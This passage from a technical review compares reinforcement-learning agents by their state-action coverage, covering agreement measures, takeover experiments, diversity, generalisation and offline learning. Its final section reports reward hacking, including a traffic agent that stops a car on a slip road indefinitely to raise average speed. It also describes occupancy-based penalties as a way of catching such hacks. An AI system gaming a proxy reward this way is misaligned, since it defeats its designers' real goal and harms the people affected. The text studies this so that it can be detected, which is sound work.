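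An imitator that copies an expert's actions almost perfectly can therefore still perform badly. A small error can take it to a state that the expert's demonstrations don't cover, where it is likely to make larger errors. In the worst case, the loss in return grows with 1/(1 − γ)² when an imitator matches actions, but only with 1/(1 − γ) when it matches occupancy measures. For γ = 0.99, these factors are 10,000 and 100.

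Conversely, two Miner agents that always move left but use different actions to do it have an action part of 1 and a state part of 0.

### A procedure for telling the two apart

To find out which kind of difference they have, an analyst can take three measurements:

1. Remove the actions from both logs and compare the states alone, using the same set difference or total variation distance as before.
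2. Find the states that appear in both logs and compute how often the agents choose the same action there.
3. Give each agent the states from the other's log and record the action it would take.

On the board, the two agents visit seven squares between them and share one, so their states differ by 86%. They choose different actions in the shared square, so their agreement is 0%. That figure covers only a quarter of each agent's time, and the report should state this share next to the agreement. If the policies differ only in the top left, the third measurement shows that each agent would act as the other does in three of the four squares the other visits, which can't be determined from the logs alone.

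| States overlap | Actions agree | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly | Mostly | Similar behaviour |
| Mostly | Rarely | Different habits that lead to the same places |
| Rarely | Mostly | A few choices, or chance, send the agents different ways |
| Rarely | Rarely | Different behaviour, perhaps partly because each agent is in unfamiliar states |

The third measurement should use the original states rather than the bins or clusters from the matching step. Two visits in the same bin can be different situations, in which even a single agent would act differently. For an agent with memory, the measurement should also include the steps that led to each state, since the agent's choice may depend on them.

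### Which states to sample

Analysts can test an image classifier on a fixed set of pictures, but they have no such set for an agent. Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023), in *VISITOR*, a visual tool for exploring agents' behaviour, point out that an analyst controls only the starting states, since later states depend on the policy and the environment.

The usual choice is to sample equal numbers of states from each agent's evaluation runs. Agreement on each agent's states should be reported separately, because an average would hide a case where the agents agree on one agent's states and disagree on the other's. Sampling at random from all possible states suits a different question, such as how the agents would cope after an unusual disturbance, and many of those states may be ones that neither agent ever reaches.

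Because neighbouring steps are so alike, a few states from each of many episodes are more informative than every state from a few episodes. Uncertainty should again be estimated by resampling whole episodes.

### What agreement to expect by chance

Suppose two driving agents each stay in their lane on 95% of steps and change lanes on the rest, independently of each other. They would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of steps by chance. Always guessing "stay" would predict either agent's action on 95% of steps. An agreement figure therefore needs at least one of these baselines next to it, computed on the same states.

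If agents sample their actions, even an agent compared with itself will match less than 100% of the time. A policy that goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3 repeats its own choice only 58% of the time. Comparing the probabilities directly avoids this problem. Comparing only the most probable actions can exaggerate small differences, because two policies that go left with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 are nearly identical but have different most probable actions.

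Another useful baseline is how often an agent agrees with itself slightly later in training. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that the highest-valued action changes in a large fraction of states within a handful of learning updates. Their main example was DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for each action, playing Atari games. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how an update changes a network's outputs even for states outside the batch of training data. If an agent disagrees with its own slightly later version on 20% of states, 25% disagreement between two separately trained agents is much less striking than it looks.

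### Letting one agent take over from another

Letting an agent continue from a state that another agent reached shows whether differences between their actions matter, which comparing single actions does not. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained 160 agents to control simulated walking robots, ten for each combination of four algorithms and four robots. They recorded 200 runs from each agent, kept the 100 with the highest returns and took five states from each of those runs. Other agents then had to continue from those states, and failed if the simulator ended the run, for example because the robot fell over.

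The table gives failure rates for two of the algorithms. "Own" means that agents continued from their own states, and "other" means that they took over from different agents trained with the same algorithm.

| Robot | PPO, own | PPO, other | SAC, own | SAC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker2d | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
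| Ant | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The starting states were manageable, since the agents that had reached them almost always carried on successfully. Lan and colleagues also plotted the states of six Humanoid agents on a flat map and found almost no overlap, even between agents trained with the same algorithm. Such maps can exaggerate the gaps between groups, but videos of the robots suggested that each agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in a distinct posture. An agent that took over therefore had to move from the previous agent's posture to its own without falling.

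The Ant results show that low overlap doesn't always lead to failure. The agents' states overlapped just as little there, but a four-legged robot is hard to tip over.

The results also suggest that an agent's choices in unfamiliar states should be treated with caution. When SAC agents took over from one another on Humanoid, their own value estimates averaged 103 in states where they went on to fail and 305 where they succeeded, compared with 590 in their own states. A low estimate can therefore be a sign that an agent's choice may be unreliable. SAC agents that sometimes started from states in their own old runs during training failed less than a third as often in most settings.

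### Similar rules, different choices

Liu's study of CartPole and Acrobot shows how much comparing logged pairs can differ from comparing choices. Liu lists each agent's rules, each of which pairs a cell with the action the agent took on at least 70% of its training visits to that cell.

The study trained each agent for 300 episodes and looked most closely at the agents with seeds 11 and 29.

| | CartPole | Acrobot |
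|---|---|---|
| Mean Jaccard similarity of rule lists | 0.557 | 0.096 |
| Cells on all eight lists | 38 | 2 |
| Of these, same action on every list | 38 | 0 |
| Cells on both lists, seeds 11 and 29 | 77 | 98 |
| Of these, conflicting actions | 0 | 77 |

On CartPole, the lists for seeds 11 and 29 had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58 and gave the same action in all 77 shared cells. Liu had predicted that two such agents would also agree in most new situations. The study tested this by comparing the agents' most probable actions in 5,000 new states from each agent's runs. The agents agreed in 51.38% of the 10,000 states, with a 95% interval of about 50.5% to 52.3%. Always guessing each agent's more common action on its own states would be right 51.32% of the time.

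That looks as if the agents' choices were unrelated, but the counts show a much more regular pattern:

| States taken from | Seed 11 pushes left / right | Seed 29 pushes left / right | Same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 11's runs | 2,472 / 2,528 | 0 / 5,000 | 2,528 |
| Seed 29's runs | 4,994 / 6 | 2,604 / 2,396 | 2,610 |

Each agent alternates between left and right in its own states but almost always pushes in one direction in the other agent's states. If seed 29 always pushes right in seed 11's states, the two agree exactly when seed 11 pushes right, which is also seed 11's more common action there. The agreement therefore had to be almost equal to the baseline. The two totals, 5,138 and 5,132, differ only by the six states in which seed 11 did not push in its usual direction.

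The agents seem to operate in different parts of the state space, and each reacts to the other's part with a constant push. Liu offers this as one possible explanation. The constant push could be a sensible correction towards the agent's own preferred position, like the Humanoid agents' changes of posture, or a mistake that drops the pole. Letting each agent take over from the other would show which it is.

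The fresh-state test doesn't use the grid, so coarse bins can't have caused its low agreement. But they may have made the rules look more alike than the policies are. Suppose visits are spread evenly over a cell that runs from 0 to 1. Agent A pushes right above 0.3 and left below it, while agent B pushes right below 0.7 and left above it. Both push right on 70% of visits, so they get the same rule, but they choose the same action only between 0.3 and 0.7, or 40% of the time. Across all 28 CartPole pairs, the average agreement in shared cells was 0.999. Liu attributes this to the coarse grid and concludes that agreement in shared cells gives almost no information about whether the policies are alike.

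A mismatch in how the agents chose actions may also have contributed, because the rules came from actions sampled during training while the test used the finished agents' most probable actions. In another experiment, Liu combined all eight agents' rules into one policy and found that this mismatch mattered a great deal on Acrobot, where the average return was −443 with rules from sampled actions and −142 with rules from most probable actions. On CartPole, switching to most probable actions made little difference, lowering the return from 206 to 191. The mismatch therefore seems a weaker explanation for the CartPole pair, though the study didn't repeat the agreement test with the rules from most probable actions. Training logs also mix early and late versions of each policy, whereas the fresh-state test uses only the finished agents.

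Computing agreement only on the fresh states that fall in the 77 shared cells would help separate these causes. Low agreement there would point to the bins or the training log, and high agreement would point to the agents spending their time in different cells.

The study tested agreement for one pair of agents on one task. The pair was also badly matched, because seed 11 reached the maximum return of 500 while seed 29 averaged 131, the lowest of the eight. The narrow interval around 51.38% reflects variation between episodes and doesn't show how much other agents would agree. One pair is enough to show that similar rules don't guarantee similar choices, but it can't support Liu's stronger statement that rule overlap carries no information about agreement. Testing that would require comparing the two measures across many pairs.

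### When differences in actions mislead

Researchers who train sets of varied agents need a measure of difference that rewards real variety. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, argue that measures of action differences often fail to do this. In their example, an agent has to cross a five-by-five grid from the top left to the bottom right. Two of their policies stay close to the diagonal, and a third follows the edge. Most people would consider the two diagonal routes the most alike.

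| Measure | Two diagonal routes | Diagonal and edge |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps where the policies disagree | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Optimal transport between visited squares | 5.7 | 11.3 |

The two diagonal routes meet repeatedly, and their policies choose different actions wherever they meet. The diagonal and edge policies differ only in the starting square and, by assumption, would act alike everywhere else. That one difference sends them to different parts of the grid, much as on the three-by-three board. Counting disagreements therefore exaggerates the difference between the two diagonal routes, which are similar, and almost misses the difference between the diagonal and edge routes.

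A more practical example is simulated football, where a player far from the ball can take random actions without affecting play. An action-based measure would count this as a new strategy, so an agent trained with a reward for variety could easily earn that reward this way.

Fu and colleagues instead measure how far apart the agents' states are:

$$D(A,B)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim\Gamma}\left[g\left(\mathrm{dist}(s,s')\right)\right].$$

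Here Γ pairs states visited by A with states visited by B, in proportion to how often each agent visits them. The function g increases with distance. One version uses a kernel and another uses optimal transport. Routes that run side by side then count as more alike than routes on opposite edges, as in the ten-square corridor.

They tested their method on three football scenarios by training four policies in a row, each of which had to differ from the earlier ones, and counting the distinct strategies among the four. The numbers below are averages over three seeds.

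| What had to differ | Three against one | Counterattack | Corner kick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| States, optimal transport | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| States, kernel | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| States and actions, kernel | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Adding actions to the kernel version made no difference with three players but hurt in the two scenarios with eleven, where more players can vary their actions without changing the game. With three seeds per result, the smaller gaps may be due to chance. The researchers say the problem may not arise for walking robots, whose actions are closely tied to their states.

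State-based measures can also overstate how varied agents' strategies are. In the counterattack scenario, one set of agents passed the ball in four distinct ways, while another kept passing to the same player. The repetitive set scored higher on a standard measure of how widely states were spread, 0.0397 against 0.0378, because its players shot from more varied positions. Fu and colleagues therefore counted strategies by who passed to whom. State distance works well for comparing where agents go, but the analyst still has to decide which parts of the state matter.

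### Showing people where agents disagree

The same split helps people who compare agents by watching them. Metz and colleagues' tool draws the states from many episodes on one map, which shows where each agent goes. It also highlights decision points, where episodes that had followed the same path separate. The user can then examine those choices without watching hours of video.

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) presents a program that finds such choices automatically. The program runs one agent and checks at every step which action the other would choose. When the two agents' choices differ, it lets the second agent act for a few steps, records where it ends up and returns it to the state where the choices differed. It then repeats the process with the roles swapped, because the agent in control determines which states come up.

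This can produce far too many disagreements to watch, and most may not matter. A car that overtakes on the left and one that overtakes on the right can end up in the same place. The program therefore ranks each disagreement by

$$\left|V(s_A)-V(s_B)\right|,$$

where s_A and s_B are the states the two agents have reached after the same number of steps, and V adds both agents' estimates of a state's value on a common scale. The user sees the five highest-ranked disagreements as short clips, with both agents on the screen together. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) adapted the idea to a single agent in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, with clips that show where its preferred action and its second choice would lead.

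In a study with 74 people, Amitai and Amir tested whether the clips help users pick the better of two Frogger agents. One group saw clips of disagreements, and the other saw separate clips of the moments each agent rated most important. The first group chose the better agent significantly more often in all three comparisons, but was no more confident. In a second study, 45 people answered questions about the driving habits of agents trained with different rewards. The disagreement clips were significantly better in one comparison, mostly because the other method's clips happened to show one agent only in the bottom lane.

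These results fit the ranking, which favours disagreements that affect value and can overlook differences in behaviour that don't. On the three-by-three board, the right-first and down-first agents choose different first moves, but at every step both are the same number of moves from the goal. If their value estimates are accurate, their only disagreement gets a score of zero.

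## What coverage differences say about performance and generalisation

Comparing the state-action pairs that two agents explored would be more useful if it predicted which agent does better, especially in unfamiliar conditions. Bono and colleagues, who introduced the set difference for explored pairs, looked for evidence that it does. Their study is best known for the separate finding that agents often did better in a noisy game if they had trained without the noise.

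### Training without noise and testing with it

The study covers 60 variants of simplified Atari games: 33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. The variants differ in the layout of the board, in how the ghosts or the opposing paddle move, and in how much noise the researchers added to the transition probabilities. If T(s′|s,a) is the original probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, the noisy version is

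$$T_\delta(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{|S|\,T(s'\mid s,a)+\delta_{s'}}{|S|+\sum_{x}\delta_{x}}.$$

Here |S| is the number of states, and each δ is a random number drawn around zero, with a spread of 0.1 in low-noise games and 0.5 in high-noise games. About half of the δs are negative, so the formula gives negative values for many moves that the original game rules out. If the program sets those values to zero and the spreads are standard deviations, about 4% of moves in a low-noise game and 17% in a high-noise game jump to a more or less arbitrary state.

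Each comparison involves two agents that take the same test in a noisy game. The noise-trained agent also trained in that game, while the noise-free agent trained in the original one. Most of the agents are tabular, which means that they store a separate value Q(s,a) for every state-action pair. After each move, an agent that uses Q-learning updates the stored value:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma\max_{b}Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\right).$$

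The target, in the last bracket, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action b. The learning rate α was 0.05, so each visit closes 5% of the gap between the stored value and the target. The other algorithm, SARSA, uses the next action the agent actually takes instead of the best one.

The noise-free agent often scored higher than the noise-trained agent, even though the noise-trained agent had trained under test conditions. These results are averages over 500 agents, each trained for 1,000 episodes. The noise-free agent scored higher on several Pac-Man boards at both noise levels and at least as high in Pong and Breakout. The same happened when agents trained with randomly moving ghosts were tested against ghosts that could teleport. A smaller experiment with DQN, which uses a neural network instead of a table, gave similar results with 50 agents and 10,000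 episodes.

Bono and colleagues compare the effect to learning tennis indoors, where a player can master the basics without wind. The update rule suggests a more specific reason. If the target stays fixed, a stored value moves 40% of the way to it in ten visits and 92% in fifty. Noise spreads the same 1,000 episodes over more state-action pairs and makes the targets vary. Many of the noise-trained agent's values may therefore still be far off when training ends, which the agents' visited sets would not show.

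### A correlation with an unexpected sign

The noise-free agent lost in some variants, so Bono and colleagues could check whether its losses coincided with differences in exploration. In one Pac-Man variant where it won, the two agents had explored almost exactly the same pairs, while in another where it lost, a large share of the pairs appeared in only one agent's record. On average, the set difference was significantly larger in the variants where the noise-free agent lost, in both Pac-Man and Pong.

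Bono and colleagues also calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares the rankings of two quantities and runs from −1 to 1, between set difference and reward gap. They define the reward gap as the noise-free agent's reward minus the noise-trained agent's. Large set differences went with losses for the noise-free agent, so the correlation should be negative. But they report +0.43 for Pac-Man and +0.26 for Pong, and the version published at the AAAI conference in 2025 contains both the definition and the positive signs.

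The group result and the correlation could both be right, because one extreme value affects an average more than a ranking. Five made-up variants show how:

| Variant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Set difference | 5% | 90% | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The average set difference is 47.5% where the noise-free agent loses and 20% where it wins, yet the Spearman correlation is +0.4. The correlation may be positive because the researchers subtracted the rewards in the opposite order. That would fit their conclusion that noise-free training does well when exploration patterns are similar.

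The link is weak, whatever its direction. A rank correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation in the rankings, and one of 0.26 for about 7%. Both correlations are reported with p < 0.005, but a correlation of 0.26 needs about 115 independent data points to reach that level. Pong has only 18 variants, or 72 combinations of variant, algorithm and exploration method. With 18 points, a correlation of 0.26 would have a p-value of about 0.3. The calculation therefore probably included many comparisons that share a variant and so are not independent.

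The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. The group comparison is reported as p < 0.05 in the text but p < 0.001 in the figure caption. The losing example comes from one Pac-Man board according to the text and another according to the caption, and the penalty for dying is 200 points in the main text but 500 in the appendix. These inconsistencies are a reason to treat the exploration result as provisional, though they don't undermine the finding that noise-free training often performs better.

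Even a strong correlation would not show that exploration caused the reward gap. The agents trained in different games, so the set difference partly reflects which pairs each game made possible. Noise that changes a game a lot could send the noise-trained agent to unusual positions and also make skills learned without noise less useful, in which case the change in the game would cause both the set difference and the reward gap. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since an agent that learns to survive reaches later stages of the game and visits new pairs there. Bono and colleagues do not report the set difference between two agents trained in the same game, so readers can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

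### Equal scores, different places

Agents trained in the same game can also visit different states. In an experiment with eight Atari games, researchers used PPO to train five agents per game that differed only in their seeds. They ran each trained agent for 30 episodes, sampled 5,000 of its screen images and sorted the images from all five agents into 100 clusters. They then used total variation distance to measure how differently two agents' images were spread over the clusters.

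The researchers repeated the calculation with 50 and 200 clusters. Agents are numbered by score, with the best first.

| Agents compared | 50 clusters | 200 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, every pair | 0.05 | 0.09–0.11 |
| Enduro, every pair | 0.08–0.13 | 0.17–0.20 |
| KungFuMaster, 1 and 5 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Pong, 1 and 5 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Qbert, 1 and 2 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qbert, 1 and 3 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

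Two samples of 5,000 independent images from a single agent would be about 0.06 apart with 50 equally common clusters and about 0.11 apart with 200. The distances between the Freeway agents are therefore no larger than we would expect between two samples from the same agent.

Agents generally visited similar state-action pairs in games where their scores were similar. Freeway scores ranged only from 21.27 to 22.03. In KungFuMaster, scores ranged from 3,600 to 37,453, and the weakest agent had a coverage distance of more than 0.7 from each of the others.

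Qbert and Pong don't fit this pattern. The three best Qbert agents reached the same top score, but the first and second were 0.83 apart with 100 clusters, while the first and third were almost indistinguishable. Pong scores also varied little between seeds, yet the lowest-scoring agent was at least 0.57 from every other agent. Agents can therefore see very different images and still perform similarly. Agents that are a small distance apart in this experiment may also earn different returns, because the clusters leave out actions and can merge images that lead to different rewards.

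To test whether the networks' random starting weights caused the differences, the researchers trained five more agents in each of four games from one shared set of starting weights. Qbert scores still ranged from 800 to 4,050 and Boxing scores from 91 to 100, and the agents in both games again differed in what they saw. Freeway agents remained similar. Chance events during training are therefore enough to make agents differ, at least in some games.

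The researchers conclude that differences in experience are a main cause of differences in performance. Their data can't establish this, because the images come from agents that had finished training. They show the situations each policy reaches, not the ones it learned from. A weak KungFuMaster agent sees few situations because it loses early, whatever made it weak. The data also lack actions. A better test would log state-action pairs from the start of training and check whether the agents' visits diverge before their scores do. The researchers propose studying this timing in future work.

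### Coverage and learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything for itself. Its performance therefore can't influence which pairs are in the record, as it can in ordinary training. Schweighofer and colleagues used this setting to study how the data affect learning. They describe a dataset D by two numbers:

$$\mathrm{SACo}(D)=\frac{u(D)}{u(D_{\text{ref}})},\qquad \mathrm{TQ}(D)=\frac{g(D)-g_{\min}}{g_{\text{expert}}-g_{\min}}.$$

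State-action coverage (SACo) is the number of distinct state-action pairs in a dataset, u, relative to the number in a reference dataset, which here is the complete training record of a DQN agent. Trajectory quality (TQ) rescales the dataset's average return, g(D), so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy found in ordinary training scores 1.

SACo is a simplified version of entropy, which is highest when a policy visits all state-action pairs equally often. In a five-by-five grid, Schweighofer and colleagues calculate an entropy of 4.27 for a random policy and 3.88 for an expert that acts at random half the time, equivalent to visiting about 72 and 48 pairs equally often. SACo uses the number of distinct pairs in a dataset, which is easier to interpret and sets an upper limit on the equivalent number calculated from entropy.

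The researchers built datasets of five kinds: random play, expert play, a mixture of the two, expert play with 20% random actions, and the full training record. With six environments and five seeds, this made 150 datasets. They trained nine algorithms five times on each, for a total of 6,750 runs. Three groups of algorithms gave the clearest results:

| Algorithms | How they learn | Datasets that suited them |
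|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Copy the recorded actions | High TQ |
| DQN, QRDQN, REM | Estimate the value of any action, with no restriction | High SACo |
| BCQ, CQL, CRR | Estimate values but stay close to the recorded behaviour | High TQ, high SACo or moderate levels of both |

The same coverage can be enough for one algorithm but not for another. On the three-by-three board, a dataset of the right-first agent's runs contains only 4 of the 32 possible pairs, but an agent that copies it gets the best possible return. DQN may fail with the same data because it has to estimate values for actions that the dataset doesn't contain. If it overrates one of them, it can't try the action and discover the mistake. With a dataset of random wandering that covers all 32 pairs, DQN can work out a shortest route, while an agent that copies the data will wander too.

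SACo measures how many state-action pairs a dataset covers, but not which ones. Datasets from the right-first and down-first agents would have the same SACo but no pairs in common. The measure suits the deterministic environments in this study, where one visit to a pair is enough to learn its outcome. In a noisy game, an agent needs repeated visits to learn how often each outcome occurs.

The experiment's results are still correlations, because datasets of different kinds differ in more than coverage and return. Schweighofer and colleagues also tested each agent in the real environment at intervals and kept its best result, which someone with only a dataset could not do.

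A similar link appears in world models, which are programs that predict what will happen after an action. *Zero-shot World Models via Search in Memory* (2025) found that wider coverage of a model's internal state space was correlated with lower prediction error. The correlation was strongest for PlaNet, an existing learned model used as the baseline.

### Good experience that an agent does not use

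An agent that gathers its own data may come across excellent behaviour and still fail to learn it. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) compares the average return of a learned policy with the best experience the agent generated during training. In a deterministic game, the agent could repeat that best return by replaying the same actions. Across several environments and algorithms, the best experience was two to three times better than the learned policy. Rewarding agents for exploring, or giving them larger networks, increased the gap.

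In games with random events, luck accounts for part of such a gap. If an agent's returns follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, the best of 1,000 episodes will be around 197, even if the agent has nothing left to learn. Berseth's result is still a reason not to treat a visited pair as a learned one. Two agents could visit the same set of pairs, including the same winning route, and only one of them might be able to repeat that route.

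### Wider coverage and new situations

A standard test of generalisation trains an agent on a limited set of contexts, such as particular room layouts, and tests it on others. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes test contexts that an agent could have reached during training from those it could not. Coverage helps directly in reachable contexts, because an agent that acts optimally in every state it can reach in training will also act optimally in the test. In unreachable contexts, every state is new, so wider training coverage can help only indirectly.

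Their example of an indirect benefit is a cross-shaped board with the goal in the centre. Each of four training contexts has its own background colour and starting arm. On the best routes, each colour always appears with the same arm, so an agent can learn to choose its move from the colour alone. If it also visits the other three arms in each context, it sees 16 combinations of colour and arm instead of four, and the colour no longer predicts the right move.

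Weltevrede and colleagues tested this with 100 seeds. An ordinary PPO agent solved all four training contexts but failed when the background had a new colour, while an agent that had trained more widely could generalise. Once trained, the two agents could take the same routes and earn the same return in the training contexts, so the difference between them would appear in the state-action pairs they visited during training but not in those they visited when evaluated there.

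A larger experiment used Four Rooms, a grid of connected rooms where an agent has to find a goal. Agents trained on 200 contexts and took their test on 200 unreachable ones, with 20 seeds per method. The researchers compared two ways of exploring more:

- Explore-Go starts each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps. The agent then acts normally from wherever it is, and learns only from this second part.
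- Temporally equalized exploration, or TEE, runs several copies of the agent that explore to different degrees throughout training.

TEE explored a larger share of the reachable state-action pairs than Explore-Go but generalised worse. The same was true of an ordinary DQN agent with increased exploration.

The researchers attribute this to how accurately the agents learned action values. DQN calculates an action's value partly from its value estimates for the next action. If exploration keeps leading the agent away from the actions its policy would choose, those estimates stay unreliable, and the error spreads to earlier states. An Explore-Go agent follows its own policy from each new starting point and observes the results. Its average value error across the reachable states was much lower than TEE's.

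Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't fully separate the effect of coverage from the effect of accuracy. In another test, they added a few random moves to DQN's training data, and generalisation improved slightly even though the value error rose. Most of their tasks also involve reaching a particular place or position. *Explore-Go* (2024), the first version of the paper, reported that the method helped in some ProcGen games but not in others, and suggested that this was because the exploratory steps had not produced interesting new starting states.

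In a later paper, *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) remove much of the uncertainty about values by using distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate a trained teacher. This let them choose the training states separately from the policy the network had to learn. In one task, a robot arm has to move its hand to a goal, and its shoulder can be anywhere on a circle around that goal. The researchers trained networks with a few evenly spaced shoulder positions and tested them with others.

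| Training positions | Largest angle to the nearest one | κ | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 45° | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 22.5° | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

Training returns are almost identical, although the network with eight training positions does nearly three times as well in the test as the one with two. The quantity κ comes from a theorem in the same study, which limits how far the return in new contexts can fall below the best possible:

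$$J^*-J\le C\left(\kappa\,C_1+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt N}\right).$$

N is the number of networks whose outputs the final policy averages, and C, C₁ and C₂ depend on the task and the networks. κ is the distance between the least well covered test context and its nearest training context. For rotations it equals 2 sin(θ/2), where θ is the largest angle in the table. Eight training positions within a few degrees of one another would leave κ close to its maximum of 2, so κ depends on how the training contexts are spread as well as how many there are. The proof makes strong assumptions, including infinitely wide networks, but the experimental results follow the same pattern with ordinary networks.

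Agents can also get wider coverage without new training contexts. In another version of the task, the arm's starting pose also differed between the four training contexts. Adding runs from other starting poses in those contexts raised the test return from 0.39 to 0.48 when the researchers chose the poses by rotation, and to 0.49 when they chose them at random. The training return fell slightly, from 1.20 to 1.11 and 1.14 respectively.

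The clearest evidence that coverage is not enough comes from Four Rooms. The teacher scored 0.92 in its training contexts and 0.74 in new ones. The researchers then created a dataset that was half the teacher's own runs and half the runs of an agent that only explored. They trained ten networks on it in two ways and averaged the networks' outputs:

| Method | What the networks learn in each state | Training return | Test return |
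|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | The teacher's action probabilities | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Behavioural cloning | The action in the dataset | 0.91 | 0.20 |

Both sets of networks learned from the same kind of mixed data and did almost equally well in training. The cloned networks also learned to copy the explorer's moves, which earned no reward. Comparing the state-action pairs visited in the two datasets would not predict the difference in test returns.

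### Reading a small or a large difference

If two agents visited nearly the same state-action pairs during training, a failure to encounter the relevant situations is unlikely to explain why one did badly. This holds only if the rule for matching pairs is fine enough to distinguish those situations. The next things to compare are how often each agent visited the shared pairs and how accurate its value estimates are there. A small difference in coverage is not evidence that the agents will perform equally well in either familiar or new contexts.

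When the coverage difference is large, the analyst should check whether the missing pairs matter in the test. Suppose agent A tried 1,000 pairs in training and agent B tried only 400 of them, so the set difference is 60%. The analyst can run B in the test and calculate what share of its steps use pairs it never tried in training. Missing experience is a plausible reason for a low score if that share is 40%, and a less plausible one if it is 1%, though a single unfamiliar step can still make the agent fail. For a tabular agent, the share is how often it has to act without a learned value. Neural networks can apply what they learned to similar states, so for them the distance from each test state to the nearest training state is usually more informative.

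Most of these studies compare agents or datasets that differ in several ways at once. To show that coverage itself makes a difference, a researcher has to vary it while keeping the environment, amount of training and test the same, and repeat the experiment with several seeds. *Internalized Experience* (2026) applies much of this design to language models that learn the rules of a task from recorded runs. Each larger training set contains all the smaller ones and adds examples of the same types of action on new objects and states. The number of training steps, the batch size and the test set stay fixed, so a model with wider coverage doesn't also get more training.

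## Whether a coverage difference reveals a wrong goal

An agent can explore widely, generalise well and still pursue the wrong goal. Designers often can't specify exactly what they want, so they train the agent on a proxy, a simpler reward that usually correlates with it. The agent may then score well on the proxy while doing badly at the real task, which researchers call reward hacking. Such an agent often behaves strangely, and in some experiments it can be caught by comparing its state-action pairs with those of a trusted policy. But the comparison can also flag an agent that has found a better way to do the task, and it can miss an agent with the wrong goal that visits the same pairs as the trusted policy.

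### Staying close to a trusted policy

The best evidence that a coverage difference can reveal a wrong goal comes from Laidlaw and colleagues. In one of their simulations, a program controls a few cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The real aim is to keep journeys short, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. The program learned to stop a car on the slip road permanently. Cars on the motorway no longer had to let others in, so the average speed rose, but the cars stuck on the slip road never arrived. Human drivers hardly ever stop there indefinitely, so this hack would stand out in a log of the state-action pairs visited.

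Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy relative to a trusted policy, such as an imitation of human driving. Let μ₀ be the trusted policy's occupancy measure, R the true reward and R̃ the proxy. The proxy is r-correlated if r is above zero in

$$r=\sum_{s,a}\mu_0(s,a)\,\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-\tilde J_0}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-J_0}{\sigma}.$$

J₀ and J̃₀ are the trusted policy's average true and proxy rewards, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the two rewards over the pairs it visits. This is an ordinary correlation that weights each pair by the time the trusted policy spends on it. Pairs that the trusted policy never visits have no weight, so the two rewards can differ on them by any amount without affecting the correlation. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

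If a new policy has occupancy measure μ, true return J and proxy return J̃, the study's main theorem guarantees that

$$\frac{J-J_0}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{\tilde J-\tilde J_0}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0)}\right).$$

Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy return by half a standard deviation. If the chi-squared divergence is 0.36, the bracket is 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.14, so the true return rises by at least 0.175 standard deviations. If the divergence is 1, the bracket is −0.1, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the true return rises. The true return may still rise when the divergence is large, so a large divergence is not evidence by itself that anything is wrong.

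The theorem applies only if the trusted policy visits every pair that the new policy visits, since the divergence is otherwise infinite. An improvement that depends on even one new pair therefore gets no guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a better policy visits only familiar pairs, but no policy makes the bracket positive. The guarantee is still useful because the bracket is zero for the trusted policy, so a program that maximises the bracket exactly can't end up with less true reward than that policy.

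### Penalties on actions and on occupancy

To test this, Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on a proxy reward minus a penalty for diverging from the trusted policy. One version compares the agent's and the trusted policy's action probabilities in each state, and the others compare their occupancy measures. Occupancy measures are hard to calculate in large environments, so the researchers estimated the divergence with a classifier trained on the two policies' visits.

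The experiments included four tests besides the traffic simulation. One trained a language model, for which penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent, so it can't show which kind works better. In the glucose test, a program gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures health risk, while the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. In the pandemic test, a program sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. In the tomato test, a robot waters plants on a small grid, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

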